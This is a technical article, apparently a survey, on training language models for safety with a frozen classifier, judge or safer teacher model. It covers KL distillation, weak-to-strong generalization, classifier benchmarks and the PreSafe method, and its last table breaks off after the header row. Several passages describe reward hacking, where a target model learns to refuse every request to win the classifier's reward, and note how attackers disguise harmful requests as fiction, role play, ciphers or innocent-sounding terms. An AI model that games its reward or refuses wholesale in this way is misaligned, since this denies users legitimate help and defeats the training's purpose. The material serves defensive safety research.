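# Training a language model for safety with a separate classifier or a safer reference model

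## What it means to borrow safety judgement from another model

Safety training mostly teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. People can judge which requests are harmful, but this is slow and costs money. A developer can also take the judgement from a second system, called the supervisor, to train the first, called the target model. The supervisor can be a small classifier that labels requests or answers, a judge model that scores answers, or a safer language model whose behaviour the target model learns to copy. It is used only during training, unlike the safety filters that companies run alongside a deployed model.

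Sometimes the safer system is the target model itself in a different mode. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, can reason in writing before it answers or answer directly. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked it for a hands-on tutorial in trading GameStop shares with borrowed money that would multiply profits tenfold and ignore the risks. The model began developing the strategy with reasoning on, but refused with it off. That request is fairly mild, but the pattern held on a set of 300 worse ones. Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers to 22.94% of them with reasoning on and 15.39% with it off. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the figures were 23.12% and 7.63%.

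Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, found a far wider gap in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. It failed to refuse 70.9% of the harmful requests in a benchmark called StrongReject when it reasoned, and 3.1% when it did not. Leaving the reasoning off for good would be a poor fix, because the model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 50.0% to 19.3%. The safer behaviour exists, in a mode that few people would want to use, and it has to be carried over into the mode they do use. (PreSafe, the training method that Chen and colleagues propose, is one way to do it.)

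Studies disagree about whether reasoning makes models less safe in general. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) put 2,000 harmful requests to Qwen3 models of several sizes and found that every size gave more harmful answers with reasoning on, with the widest gap in the largest model. *SafeRBench* (2025) made a similar comparison on Qwen3, but found that reasoning raised the risk in the smallest model, lowered it in the mid-sized ones and raised it again at 235 billion parameters. Differences in the prompts and the judges may explain the disagreement. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested four models from different families and found that reasoning changed the outcome on at most 30% of prompts. It shifted three of the models towards complying and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B towards refusing. So a developer can't assume that switching off the reasoning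 yields a safer model to learn from, and needs another source of safety judgement when it doesn't.

### What training changes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. The model draws a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. Whether it refuses a request therefore depends on these probabilities. After a harmful request, a safe model puts most of the probability on tokens that begin a refusal and very little on "Sure".

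A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long vector of numbers called a hidden state. Hidden states can be used to predict whether a model will refuse a request before the refusal appears in its text. Ri and colleagues fitted a simple linear classifier to the hidden state at the first token of a model's reasoning. The classifier predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing.

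Training starts from a loss, a single number that measures how far the model's output is from what the developer wants. The gradient gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each of the model's weights. The training program repeatedly nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example answers, and the loss is high when the model gives their tokens low probability. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead, something assigns each a numerical reward, and the update makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

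Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction that is added to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-16 correction is the product of two thin matrices with 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% as many.

Copying another model's probabilities calls for a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) writes in its standard form:

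$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its value depends on which distribution comes first. Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens, "Sorry" and "Sure". A safe model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the target model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is about 1.15 with the safe model first (forward KL) and about 1.36 with the target model first (reverse KL). *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) explains that forward KL penalises the target model for giving too little probability to tokens that the safe model supports, while reverse KL penalises it for giving probability to tokens that the safe model finds unlikely. *PolicyAlign* (2026) argues for reverse KL in safety work because the target model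 needn't reproduce every good answer as long as it stops giving probability to bad ones.

Two numbers measure the result. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that succeed, but papers define success differently. Chen and colleagues count any reply that isn't a refusal, even a rambling and useless one, whereas Yan and colleagues count only answers that a judge rates as harmful. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Neither number means much alone, since a model that refuses everything has a perfect ASR of zero.

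### The possible supervisors

The smallest kind of supervisor is a classifier that takes only the request as input. Chen and colleagues built theirs on BERT, an older and much smaller language model that encodes text instead of generating it. Their classifier outputs the probability that the request should be refused. Because this probability doesn't depend on what the target model writes, a developer can compute it once per request and store it.

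A classifier that takes in both the request and the answer can tell a harmful reply from a harmless reply to the same request. Qwen3Guard, described in the Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), labels an exchange safe, controversial or unsafe, names the category of harm, and flags whether the answer was a refusal. The request matters even when the classifier is judging only the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe attackers who told a model to call dangerous reagents "food flavorings", which made the answer look innocent to any classifier that was given it without the request.

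A judge is a language model that scores another model's answers, usually by following written instructions. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. The distinction between a judge and a classifier isn't sharp, since the classifier Qwen3Guard is itself a language model that writes its label as text. Judges tend to be bigger. They also tend to be more flexible, since a developer can change a judge's standard by rewriting its instructions, while changing a classifier's standard would often require new training data.

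A safe teacher is a safer language model that reads the text so far and, at every position, supplies a next-token distribution rather than a verdict. The target model, now called the student, is trained to match that distribution. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used SafeLM-1.7B, a small model with safety built into its original training, to supervise students of its own size and larger. The teacher can also be a version of the student, as in *PolicyAlign*, where it is the same model with a written safety policy in its context.

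Sources of safety judgement differ greatly in how much compute they need. A linear probe is a weighted sum over hidden states that another model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues, who study deployed filters, estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. Their rule of thumb is two operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3.4 billion for a teacher the size of SafeLM-1.7B and around 0.2 billion for a BERT model of the common 110-million-parameter size. A large commercial judge needs even more compute, and it has to run again on every new answer.

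A safe teacher also has to produce a lot of output. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, an answer of 200 tokens requires 30 million teacher probabilities. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) keeps only the 16 tokens that the student thinks likeliest at each position, which reduces the total to 3,200. According to *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026), the most common shortcut is to use only the token that the student wrote. The need for probabilities also limits which models can be teachers. Companies that sell access to closed models rarely expose full next-token distributions, so a closed model can easily serve as a judge but seldom as a safe teacher in this sense.

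### How the signal enters training

One way to transfer the supervisor's judgement is through the target model's hidden states. The developer attaches a small extra output layer, called an auxiliary head, to the model. The head takes the hidden states for the request, before the model has written anything, and turns them into a number between 0 and 1. The developer trains it to match the supervisor's probability, a soft label that can express doubt, unlike a plain yes or no. The loss grows as the two numbers move apart, and its gradient flows back through the head into the layers underneath, so the hidden states shift until the supervisor's judgement is easy to predict from them. After training, the developer discards the head. This loss doesn't directly specify what the model should write, so it makes sense to pair it with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on refusals and helpful replies.

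The supervisor's output can instead serve as a reward. The target model writes several answers to a request, the supervisor scores each one, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In the simplest version in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, an answer scores 1 if the classifier labels both the reasoning and the final reply safe, and 0 otherwise. No gradient passes through the supervisor, so it can be any system that returns a number, including a commercial judge whose weights the developer never sees. The weakness is that the target model learns whatever scores well. This can lead to reward hacking, where the model scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure. A simple example is refusing every request, which scores 1 under the Qwen3Guard rule.

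A student trained with a safe teacher learns to match the teacher's next-token distributions. Both models process the same text, and the loss is the KL divergence between their distributions, summed over the positions. The text can come from the teacher, which makes the training off-policy, or from the current student, which makes it on-policy. Shang and colleagues prefer on-policy training because the teacher then corrects continuations that the student actually produces, including ones the teacher would rarely generate. This method provides far more information than the others because it gives the student a whole distribution for every token, whereas a reward is one number for an entire answer. Those distributions also reflect the teacher's style, knowledge and mistakes, not only its safety judgement.

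Classifiers are also used to select or tag data before a model is trained on it. The SafeLM-1.7B team scored web documents for risk, rewrote the moderately unsafe ones as safer text with more context, and turned the worst into refusal dialogues and educational articles.

### Where the methods came from

Matching another model's probabilities goes back to knowledge distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015. They trained a small network on the output probabilities of a large one, because the probabilities contain information that the right answers alone lack, such as which wrong answers are nearly right. Their aim was to compress the large model into one that took less compute to run but kept most of its ability. Shang and colleagues instead use a small safety specialist to supervise larger and more capable students. This raises the problem of weak-to-strong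 generalization, or how well a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor.

The reward route comes from learning from human feedback. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of behaviours, trained a reward model to predict their choices, and used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. The agent being trained already borrowed its judgement from another model, but that model had learned only from people's choices. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, which replaced the human comparisons for harmlessness with a language model's. The language model compared pairs of answers by following a short list of written principles, and its choices trained the reward model. People still made the comparisons for helpfulness.

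### Why the supervisor usually stays frozen

In most of this work, the supervisor is frozen, meaning its parameters stay fixed while the target model trains. The most obvious reason is that a frozen supervisor only has to produce outputs, so the developer doesn't need to compute or store gradients for it.

Freezing the judge also makes a run easier to reproduce, since the same text should get the same verdict throughout training. This is less certain with a commercial judge. Yan and colleagues set GPT-4.1 to its least random setting and still could not be sure it would return identical scores, and a company may change or withdraw a model at any time.

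Training can also become unstable when the teacher changes with the student. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) used the current student as its own teacher, and small chance fluctuations in token probabilities fed back into the next round of training and grew until the run diverged. A frozen teacher kept training stable but gave worse final results than one that followed the student slowly. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), however, even a teacher that moved only 5% of the way towards the student at each update did more damage than a fixed one. These experiments taught reasoning and new skills, so the results may differ for refusals.

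*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of models that teach themselves, states that freezing the teacher limits how well the model can perform. A separate classifier or judge has a related problem, because it learned from earlier text and the target model's answers move further from that text with every update.

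## Choosing a supervisor and checking it before training

A frozen supervisor makes the same mistakes at the end of training as at the start. This limits what the target model can learn from it, but it also lets the developer measure most of those mistakes before training, which costs far less than a ruined training run.

### The candidates

The easiest choice is a safety classifier that someone else has already trained. Meta's LlamaGuard, Google's ShieldGemma, Nvidia's Nemotron Safety and the Allen Institute's WildGuard are all free to download, but each applies its maker's idea of what is harmful. A company that builds tools for security researchers will want its model to answer some requests that a general-purpose classifier flags, even if that classifier is highly accurate on its maker's benchmark.

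A developer can also build a classifier from the hidden states of a capable model. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared several such classifiers with separate classifiers of different sizes. They trained the classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about building biological weapons. The crudest probe averages the hidden states over the whole prompt before scoring them. A dangerous sentence in a long prompt barely changes that average, so this probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which used about 0.6% of the main model's compute. A probe that scores every token, smooths the scores and keeps the highest one performed between separate classifiers that used 2% and 9% of the main model's compute. Retraining only the main model's final layer did better, about as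 well as a separate classifier that used 25%.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues fitted a probe to all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which hired attackers had sought help with weapons. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, slightly more than with a separate classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. But errors overlapped less between the probe and the separate classifier than between two separate classifiers, and averaging the outputs of the probe and the Haiku classifier gave the lowest attack success rate.

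Both studies are about filters for deployed models, where a probe adds almost no compute. During training, the target model's hidden states shift with every update, so a probe fitted to the old ones gradually becomes outdated. To keep the probe frozen, the developer has to attach it to a frozen copy of the model and run that copy too, so using the probe takes about as much compute as running the model itself. The extra compute hardly matters for a few thousand requests, but it becomes substantial when the probe has to score every new answer.

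A large judge is the most flexible candidate, but it may not be much better than a dedicated classifier at recognising harmful requests. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models and dedicated classifiers on five public benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, given only instructions, averaged 0.815 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Nvidia's classifier with 4 billion parameters averaged 0.809. They tried only one prompt on the closed models, so better instructions might widen the gap. A large judge is worth the expense for grading whole answers, or when the developer has an unusual policy that no existing classifier covers.

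An earlier checkpoint of the target model can also serve as the supervisor. Developers often take a model that refuses well and train it further, on mathematics or on a company's documents, and in 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data can weaken a chat model's refusals. The checkpoint from before this further training is a convenient supervisor because the developer already has it, and it shares the target's vocabulary and much of its style. It can restore lost refusals, but it can't teach the target to refuse requests that the checkpoint itself answered.

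The same is largely true of the target model with its reasoning switched off or with safety instructions in its context. These versions need no extra training, and the developer can check whether they are safer by running the model both ways on the same prompts. Chen and colleagues recorded whether a safe model refused each of several thousand requests and trained their BERT classifier on those decisions. The labels therefore show what the safe model refused, which isn't quite the same as what is harmful. If the safe model refuses a programming question about killing a process, the classifier learns to flag such questions.

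The last candidate is a small model made safe during pretraining, such as the SafeLM-1.7B that Shang and colleagues used. Its size is a concern because a model with 1.7 billion parameters may not recognise a dangerous chemistry question that a much larger target model could answer in detail.

### What to check

The test prompts should come from a different source than the training prompts. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to generate all their training data, which covered 11 categories of harm. A classifier trained on such data would probably score better on new GPT-5 prompts than on prompts from real attackers. Cunningham and Peng's team avoided this problem by testing on disguises absent from the training data and on 2,500 attacks that people had written against an earlier system.

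Ferrao and colleagues report F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. F1 is high only when both are high. The table gives the results on three of the five benchmarks and the average over all five.

| Supervisor | WildGuardTest (includes disguised requests) | XSTest (includes harmless lookalikes) | ToxicChat (real conversations) | Average of five |
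|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 4 | 0.738 | 0.836 | 0.441 | 0.691 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.512 | 0.823 | 0.703 | 0.709 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.888 | 0.945 | 0.652 | 0.804 |
| Nemotron Safety 4B | 0.852 | 0.851 | 0.733 | 0.809 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.838 | 0.860 | 0.667 | 0.782 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.880 | 0.920 | 0.676 | 0.815 |

A classifier's average score doesn't reliably predict how well it will do on any one benchmark. ShieldGemma misses so much on WildGuardTest that it looks useless, yet it had the best score of any system on OpenAI's moderation benchmark (0.814). Classifiers also tend to do well on benchmarks made by their own developers. WildGuard shares the top score on WildGuardTest, which comes from the same team, and Nvidia's Nemotron Safety leads on an Nvidia benchmark.

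**Harm categories.** Averages can hide a bad category in the same way. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests in each of ten categories and 55% in an eleventh. If the categories are equally common, its overall catch rate is still 95%. Finding the bad category takes a reasonable number of prompts in each. If the classifier catches 95 of 100 prompts in a category, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%.

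When a well-calibrated classifier gives a group of prompts a probability of 0.8, about 80% of them call for a refusal. The developer can check calibration by sorting test prompts into bands by predicted probability and counting how many in each band call for a refusal. Calibration matters most when the probability itself is the training target, because training on an overconfident classifier's labels makes the model too certain about borderline cases. The benefit of using probabilities as labels, known as soft labels, may be modest, however. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on soft labels from a larger classifier and found that yes-or-no labels worked about as well.

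XSTest includes harmless prompts that contain alarming words, but F1 combines wrong flags and missed harm in one score, so it's better to measure directly how often a classifier flags harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats, and then compared how many attacks got through. This makes the comparison fair, since any classifier can catch more attacks by flagging more of everything.

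Attackers hide harmful requests in fiction, role play, code or ciphers. A simple test is to take harmful prompts that the classifier catches in plain form, disguise them in several ways, and count how many it still catches. Harmless prompts should be disguised in the same ways, because otherwise a classifier that flags all role play would appear to be good at detecting disguised harmful requests.

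**Languages and formats.** Cunningham and Peng's team included translations, ciphers and jailbreak templates in their training data. Ferrao and colleagues annotated only English prompts and scored requests without answers. A good result on their test is no evidence of how a supervisor handles a request in Swahili, a 30-page document or the tenth turn of a conversation. If the target model will see these in training, the test set should include them.

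A supervisor that passes all these checks can still cause problems during training. The model may learn to exploit errors in the supervisor's scores (reward hacking), or it may pick up traits from a safe teacher that aren't visible in the teacher's text.

### Classifiers that state the user's intent

Many of these failures come from taking a prompt's wording at face value. A classifier can miss a harmful request placed inside a short story, or flag an innocent one because it contains the word "bomb". Ferrao and colleagues trained classifiers to write down the user's goal before giving a verdict.

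To build the AIMS dataset, researchers ran an ensemble of classifiers over a large public collection of prompts and kept those with a predicted probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. People then wrote one sentence about the user's aim in each prompt and rated each prompt's harm on a four-point scale. Although AIMS has only 1,275 prompts, training Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, to produce the intent and then the label raised its average F1 from 0.749 to 0.792.

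The team also trained the model to prefer the human-written intents over wrong ones it had generated. The best of ten runs, chosen on separate validation data, reached an F1 of 0.812, but the average was 0.795, so most of the apparent gain was probably luck.

Reinforcement learning gave the best result. The basic version rewarded the model only for a correct label in the right format, and its average F1 was 0.818. In the full version, a judge also compared the stated intent with the human one, and the average rose to 0.836, above GPT-5.4 and every dedicated classifier in the comparison. The uncertainty intervals for the two versions overlap slightly (0.807 to 0.830 and 0.824 to 0.847). Most of the gain came on XSTest, from 0.904 to 0.958, and on ToxicChat, from 0.685 to 0.743. The WildGuardTest score fell from 0.871 to 0.863. Rewarding accurate intents seems to help more with alarming words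 and ordinary conversation than with disguised requests.

The errors only partly fit this picture. On WildGuardTest, 69% of the supervised model's mistakes were harmful prompts labelled safe, often because the stated intent repeated the attacker's cover story. On ToxicChat, errors in both directions were common, and the model sometimes flagged a prompt even after correctly describing its aim as harmless. The later training methods fixed many errors of both kinds, but about 30% remained under all of them.

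The test labels for the hardest prompts are also questionable. When two annotators rated the same AIMS prompt as safe or harmful, their agreement had a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human labels matched the dataset's original labels on 72% of prompts, so if the human labels are right, a perfect classifier would score only 72% against the original ones. Small differences between supervisors on hard cases may therefore be meaningless.

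Ferrao and colleagues didn't train a target model with their classifier, so we don't know whether its better verdicts would produce a safer model. Even so, a developer with an unusual policy could label about a thousand well-chosen borderline prompts and get a competitive classifier for that policy, instead of using someone else's.

### Why the mix of prompts matters

Chen and colleagues trained their target models on roughly 5,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless prompts. A classifier that catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would mislabel about 250 of those harmful prompts and 150 of the harmless ones. On 100,000 requests from ordinary users, of which 1% are harmful, the same classifier would miss 50 harmful requests and wrongly flag 4,950 harmless ones.

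| | Training set | Ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 4,750 | 950 |
| Harmful, missed | 250 | 50 |
| Harmless, flagged | 150 | 4,950 |
| Harmless, passed | 2,850 | 94,050 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 3.1% | 83.9% |
| F1 | 0.96 | 0.28 |

F1 falls from 0.96 to 0.28 here even though the classifier hasn't changed. Harmless requests are so common in the traffic that the 5% wrongly flagged far outnumber the 950 correct flags. This base-rate effect is one reason to be careful with F1. It may also explain part of the low scores on ToxicChat, if real conversations contain relatively few harmful prompts.

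The effect matters for training because developers often want realistic prompts. If a developer collected training data by running this classifier over user traffic and writing a refusal for every flagged request, 84% of the refusals would be responses to harmless questions, and the target model would learn to refuse many such questions. In the curated set, only 3% of the refusals are wrong, but 250 of the 3,100 unflagged prompts, or 8%, are harmful requests that the target model would learn to answer. In the traffic, about 0.05% of unflagged prompts are harmful.

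Soft labels have the same problem, because a classifier's probabilities are only right for the mix of harmful and harmless prompts on which the developer checked them. Suppose a classifier is well calibrated on a test set that is half harmful, and it gives a prompt a 0.8 probability of being harmful, or odds of 4 to 1. In the curated set, where harmful prompts outnumber harmless ones 5 to 3, the odds become 20 to 3, or 87%. In the traffic, where the ratio is 1 to 99, they become 4 to 99, or about 4%. These figures assume that the three sets differ only in their proportions of harmful and harmless prompts.

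The kinds of harmless prompts matter as much as their number. The 150 wrong flags may do little damage if they are scattered over many topics, but if they are all on questions about medicines, the target model may stop answering such questions. A training set with plenty of harmless prompts about chemistry, drugs and computer security makes these errors easier to find and gives the target model more correct examples to offset them.

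A second supervisor can help find the errors. If two classifiers each err on 5% of prompts, independently of each other, they will disagree on about 760 of the 8,000 training prompts and both be wrong on about 20. People could then review only those 760. Real classifiers share many of their errors, so the benefit is smaller in practice. The findings on probes suggest pairing a probe with a separate classifier rather than using two classifiers of the same type.

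### How much weaker the supervisor may be

Most of the candidates are smaller than the model they supervise. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this situation in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and they used a small model as a stand-in for the people. Their experiment has three steps. The researcher trains a weak model on correct labels, trains a strong model on the weak model's labels, and trains another copy of the strong model on correct labels to see how well it could have done. That last score is the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then

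$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the weak teacher scores 70, the ceiling is 90 and the student reaches 82, the PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that copies its teacher gets 0, and one that does worse than its teacher gets a negative number. The measure also works for attack success rates, where lower is better, because the numerator and denominator both change sign.

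Burns and colleagues found that strong models usually did better than the weak models that supervised them. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 recovered a good part of the gap between its supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels, even when the supervisor was only as capable as GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. In reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer, strong models typically recovered only about a tenth of the gap. This is a concern for safety because deciding which answer is more acceptable is close to what a safety judge does.

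Another limitation of PGR is that students with similar scores can differ substantially in accuracy. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on science questions with labels from two different supervisors. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, the PGR was 0.46 and the student's accuracy was 77.9%. With a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor, the PGR was 0.45 and the accuracy was 88.1%. A developer who cares about the number of harmful answers should look at the student's final score first and the PGR second.

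**Pretraining.** A student model can outperform its supervisor only if it already knows something about the task. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this on 154 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B, with 1-billion-parameter models from the same families as supervisors. The students learned to predict which of two answers was more harmless or more helpful. Students from roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints did not outperform the supervisor. Later ones did, and then the scores levelled off.

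These are among the few weak-to-strong results that bear on safety, but they measure only the accuracy of a small output layer on a frozen model, not how the student responds to harmful requests. Any model worth deploying is far past the early checkpoints, so the more useful finding is that weak supervision worked best where a linear probe could already separate the two kinds of answer in the student's hidden states. In one setting, probe accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in the results. Before training, a developer can fit such a probe to the target model for each category of harm and expect difficulty where the probe's accuracy is low.

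**Capability gaps.** A weak teacher can make a strong student worse, especially when the student copies everything the teacher does. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 56.7% on a mathematics competition to match a smaller model that scored 51.3%. The student's score fell to about 50%. They then transferred only what reinforcement learning had changed in the smaller model, which they identified by comparing its token probabilities before and after that training. The student's score rose to 63.1%.

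*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) reports similar results for following instructions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had an average score of 35.2 before training. Training it on answers from an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 22.8, lowered its score to 23.4. Training it instead on answers derived from the contrast between the small model before and after preference training raised its score to 52.7. The gains were larger when the small and large models were closer in size.

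Neither experiment tested safety, but they suggest that a small safe teacher can pass on its general weakness along with its safety, and that a developer should try to transfer only the safety. A classifier has an advantage because it passes on only one judgement per request and none of its own writing. Small classifiers may also be closer to large models at making that judgement than their size suggests, given how close Nvidia's small classifier came to GPT-5.4. I expect the gap to widen on technical requests, where recognising the danger takes expertise.

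**Selective use of weak labels.** Lang and colleagues replaced the supervisor's labels on questions the student could probably answer by itself. They trained the 14-billion-parameter student to predict the probability that it could answer a question correctly. When this probability exceeded 0.8, they used the student's own answer as the label. Otherwise, they used the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, accuracy on the science questions rose from 77.9% to 83.3%. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it rose only from 65.9% to 68.6%, against a ceiling of 89.9%.

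This work concerns question answering, and applying its method to safety would be risky. The target model is being trained because its judgement about harmful requests is unreliable, and it may be confidently wrong about the requests that matter. The method also needs a source of correct labels, since the student has to learn when to trust itself.

### Random and systematic errors

The harm a weak supervisor does depends on the pattern of its errors as well as their number. Suppose a classifier mislabels five of 100 very similar harmful prompts for no discernible reason. Unless the target model memorises the five exceptions, the best it can do is treat all 100 prompts alike and refuse with a probability of about 0.95, so the errors have largely no effect on its behaviour. But if the classifier mislabels every harmful prompt written as a screenplay, the target model can easily learn that rule,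 and more data from the same classifier will reinforce it.

Because a frozen classifier is consistent, its errors are never random in the strict sense. They count as random here if the target model can't find a pattern in them. Yao and colleagues make a related distinction in a simplified mathematical model of weak-to-strong training. The bound on the student's squared distance from the correct solution settles at

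$$\frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}$$

*δ* sets the size of the training steps, *G* bounds the noise in individual updates, *μ* measures how strongly training pulls the student towards the correct solution, and *φ* is the supervisor's systematic bias. Smaller steps shrink the first term but not the second. In the paper's simulations, well-prepared students overtook the supervisor early, then slowly drifted back towards its level as they fitted its mistakes. This is a reason to stop training early, and to hold out a few hundred carefully checked labels to show when to stop.

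Asking the strong model to correct the weak labels doesn't fully solve the problem either. In label refinement, the strong model sees examples with weak labels and writes new labels. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, proved that, under their assumptions, both refinement and direct training on weak labels leave an error that no amount of data removes. With refinement, the strong model has to infer the intended task from flawed examples, and it sometimes infers the wrong one. They describe a procedure that would avoid the error but consider it impractical for real language tasks. Their experiment used grade-school mathematics, so the concern about safety training rests on their theory.

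On 5,000 harmful training prompts spread evenly over 11 categories, the classifier with one bad category mislabels about 250. Around 205 of those are in the category where it catches only 55% of harmful prompts. These errors are the most worrying, particularly if the prompts share a topic or style. A developer can look for patterns by training a simple model to predict the supervisor's errors from each prompt's category, language, length and format. If the simple model predicts the errors better than chance, the target model can probably learn them too, and people should relabel those prompts before training begins.

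## Training hidden states to predict a classifier's verdict

After checking a classifier and correcting its worst errors, a developer still has to transfer the classifier's judgement to the target model. PreSafe, which Chen and colleagues proposed in March 2026, does this through the target model's hidden states. It is meant to make a reasoning model decide whether to refuse before it starts to reason.

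### How PreSafe works

1. Collect refuse-or-answer decisions from a safe model. In the main experiments, the safe models were DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with its reasoning switched off and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.
2. Fit the BERT classifier to these decisions. Chen and colleagues used about half as many requests here as in the main training set.
3. Freeze the classifier, run it on all the training requests, and store its probabilities as soft labels.
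4. Pass each request through the target model and average the last layer's hidden states over the tokens of the request.
5. Pass the average through a linear head to get a second probability, and measure its distance from the soft label with the cross-entropy loss. Multiply this loss by 0.5 and add it to the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which trains the model to refuse harmful requests at once and to answer harmless ones with reasoning.
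6. After training, discard the head and the classifier.

The classifier saves compute because BERT can label thousands of requests quickly, while running a reasoning model on every request is slow. The target model trains through a rank-16 LoRA correction, in batches of 64, for two passes over the data. With about 8,000 requests, this is only 250 updates.

### Where the gradient comes from

Let $h_t$ be the last-layer hidden state at token $t$ of a request with $L$ tokens. The head has a weight vector $w$ and a bias $b$, and it computes

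$$z = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} h_t, \qquad g = w^\top z + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

If $q$ is the soft label from BERT, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\ell = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to $p$ is $(p-q)/(p(1-p))$, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to $g$ is $p(1-p)$. Multiplying them leaves $p-q$, the head's error. Each hidden state contributes to $g$ through $w$ and makes up $1/L$ of the average, so

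$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_t} = \frac{p-q}{L}\,w$$

Suppose BERT gives a 20-token request a soft label of 0.92 and the head outputs 0.30. Each token's hidden state then receives a gradient of (0.30 − 0.92)*w*/20 = −0.031*w*, or −0.0155*w* after the weighting of 0.5. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it adjusts the LoRA weights to push every state along *w*, which raises the head's output.

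No gradient passes through BERT, because the soft label is a stored number and the gradient starts at the head. Training would be the same if people had supplied the same probabilities. BERT can therefore have a different vocabulary and architecture from the target model.

The head's own gradient is the error times the average state, or −0.62*z* in the example. Training can therefore reduce the loss by changing *w* without changing the target model. Once the head fits the classifier's verdict, the gradient reaching the target model largely disappears. At a head output of 0.90, each state's gradient is −0.001*w* before weighting, 31 times smaller than at the start.

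There is another reason the head's loss might not change the model's answers. The model picks the first token of its reply using the last layer's state at only the final token of the prompt. The last layer's states at earlier tokens don't affect the reply, yet they make up almost all of the average. Their gradient can still affect the reply indirectly, because it flows into earlier layers, whose weights are the same for every token and whose states feed into later tokens through attention.

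### What PreSafe achieved

Chen and colleagues trained six reasoning models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on the roughly 5,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless requests. DeepSeek-V3.2 then judged whether the models refused. The table gives results on StrongReject, on hand-written jailbreaks from a public collection, and on 500 harmless requests from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

| Model | ASR on StrongReject, before → after | ASR on hand-written jailbreaks, before → after | Harmless requests refused, before → after |
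|---|---|---|---|
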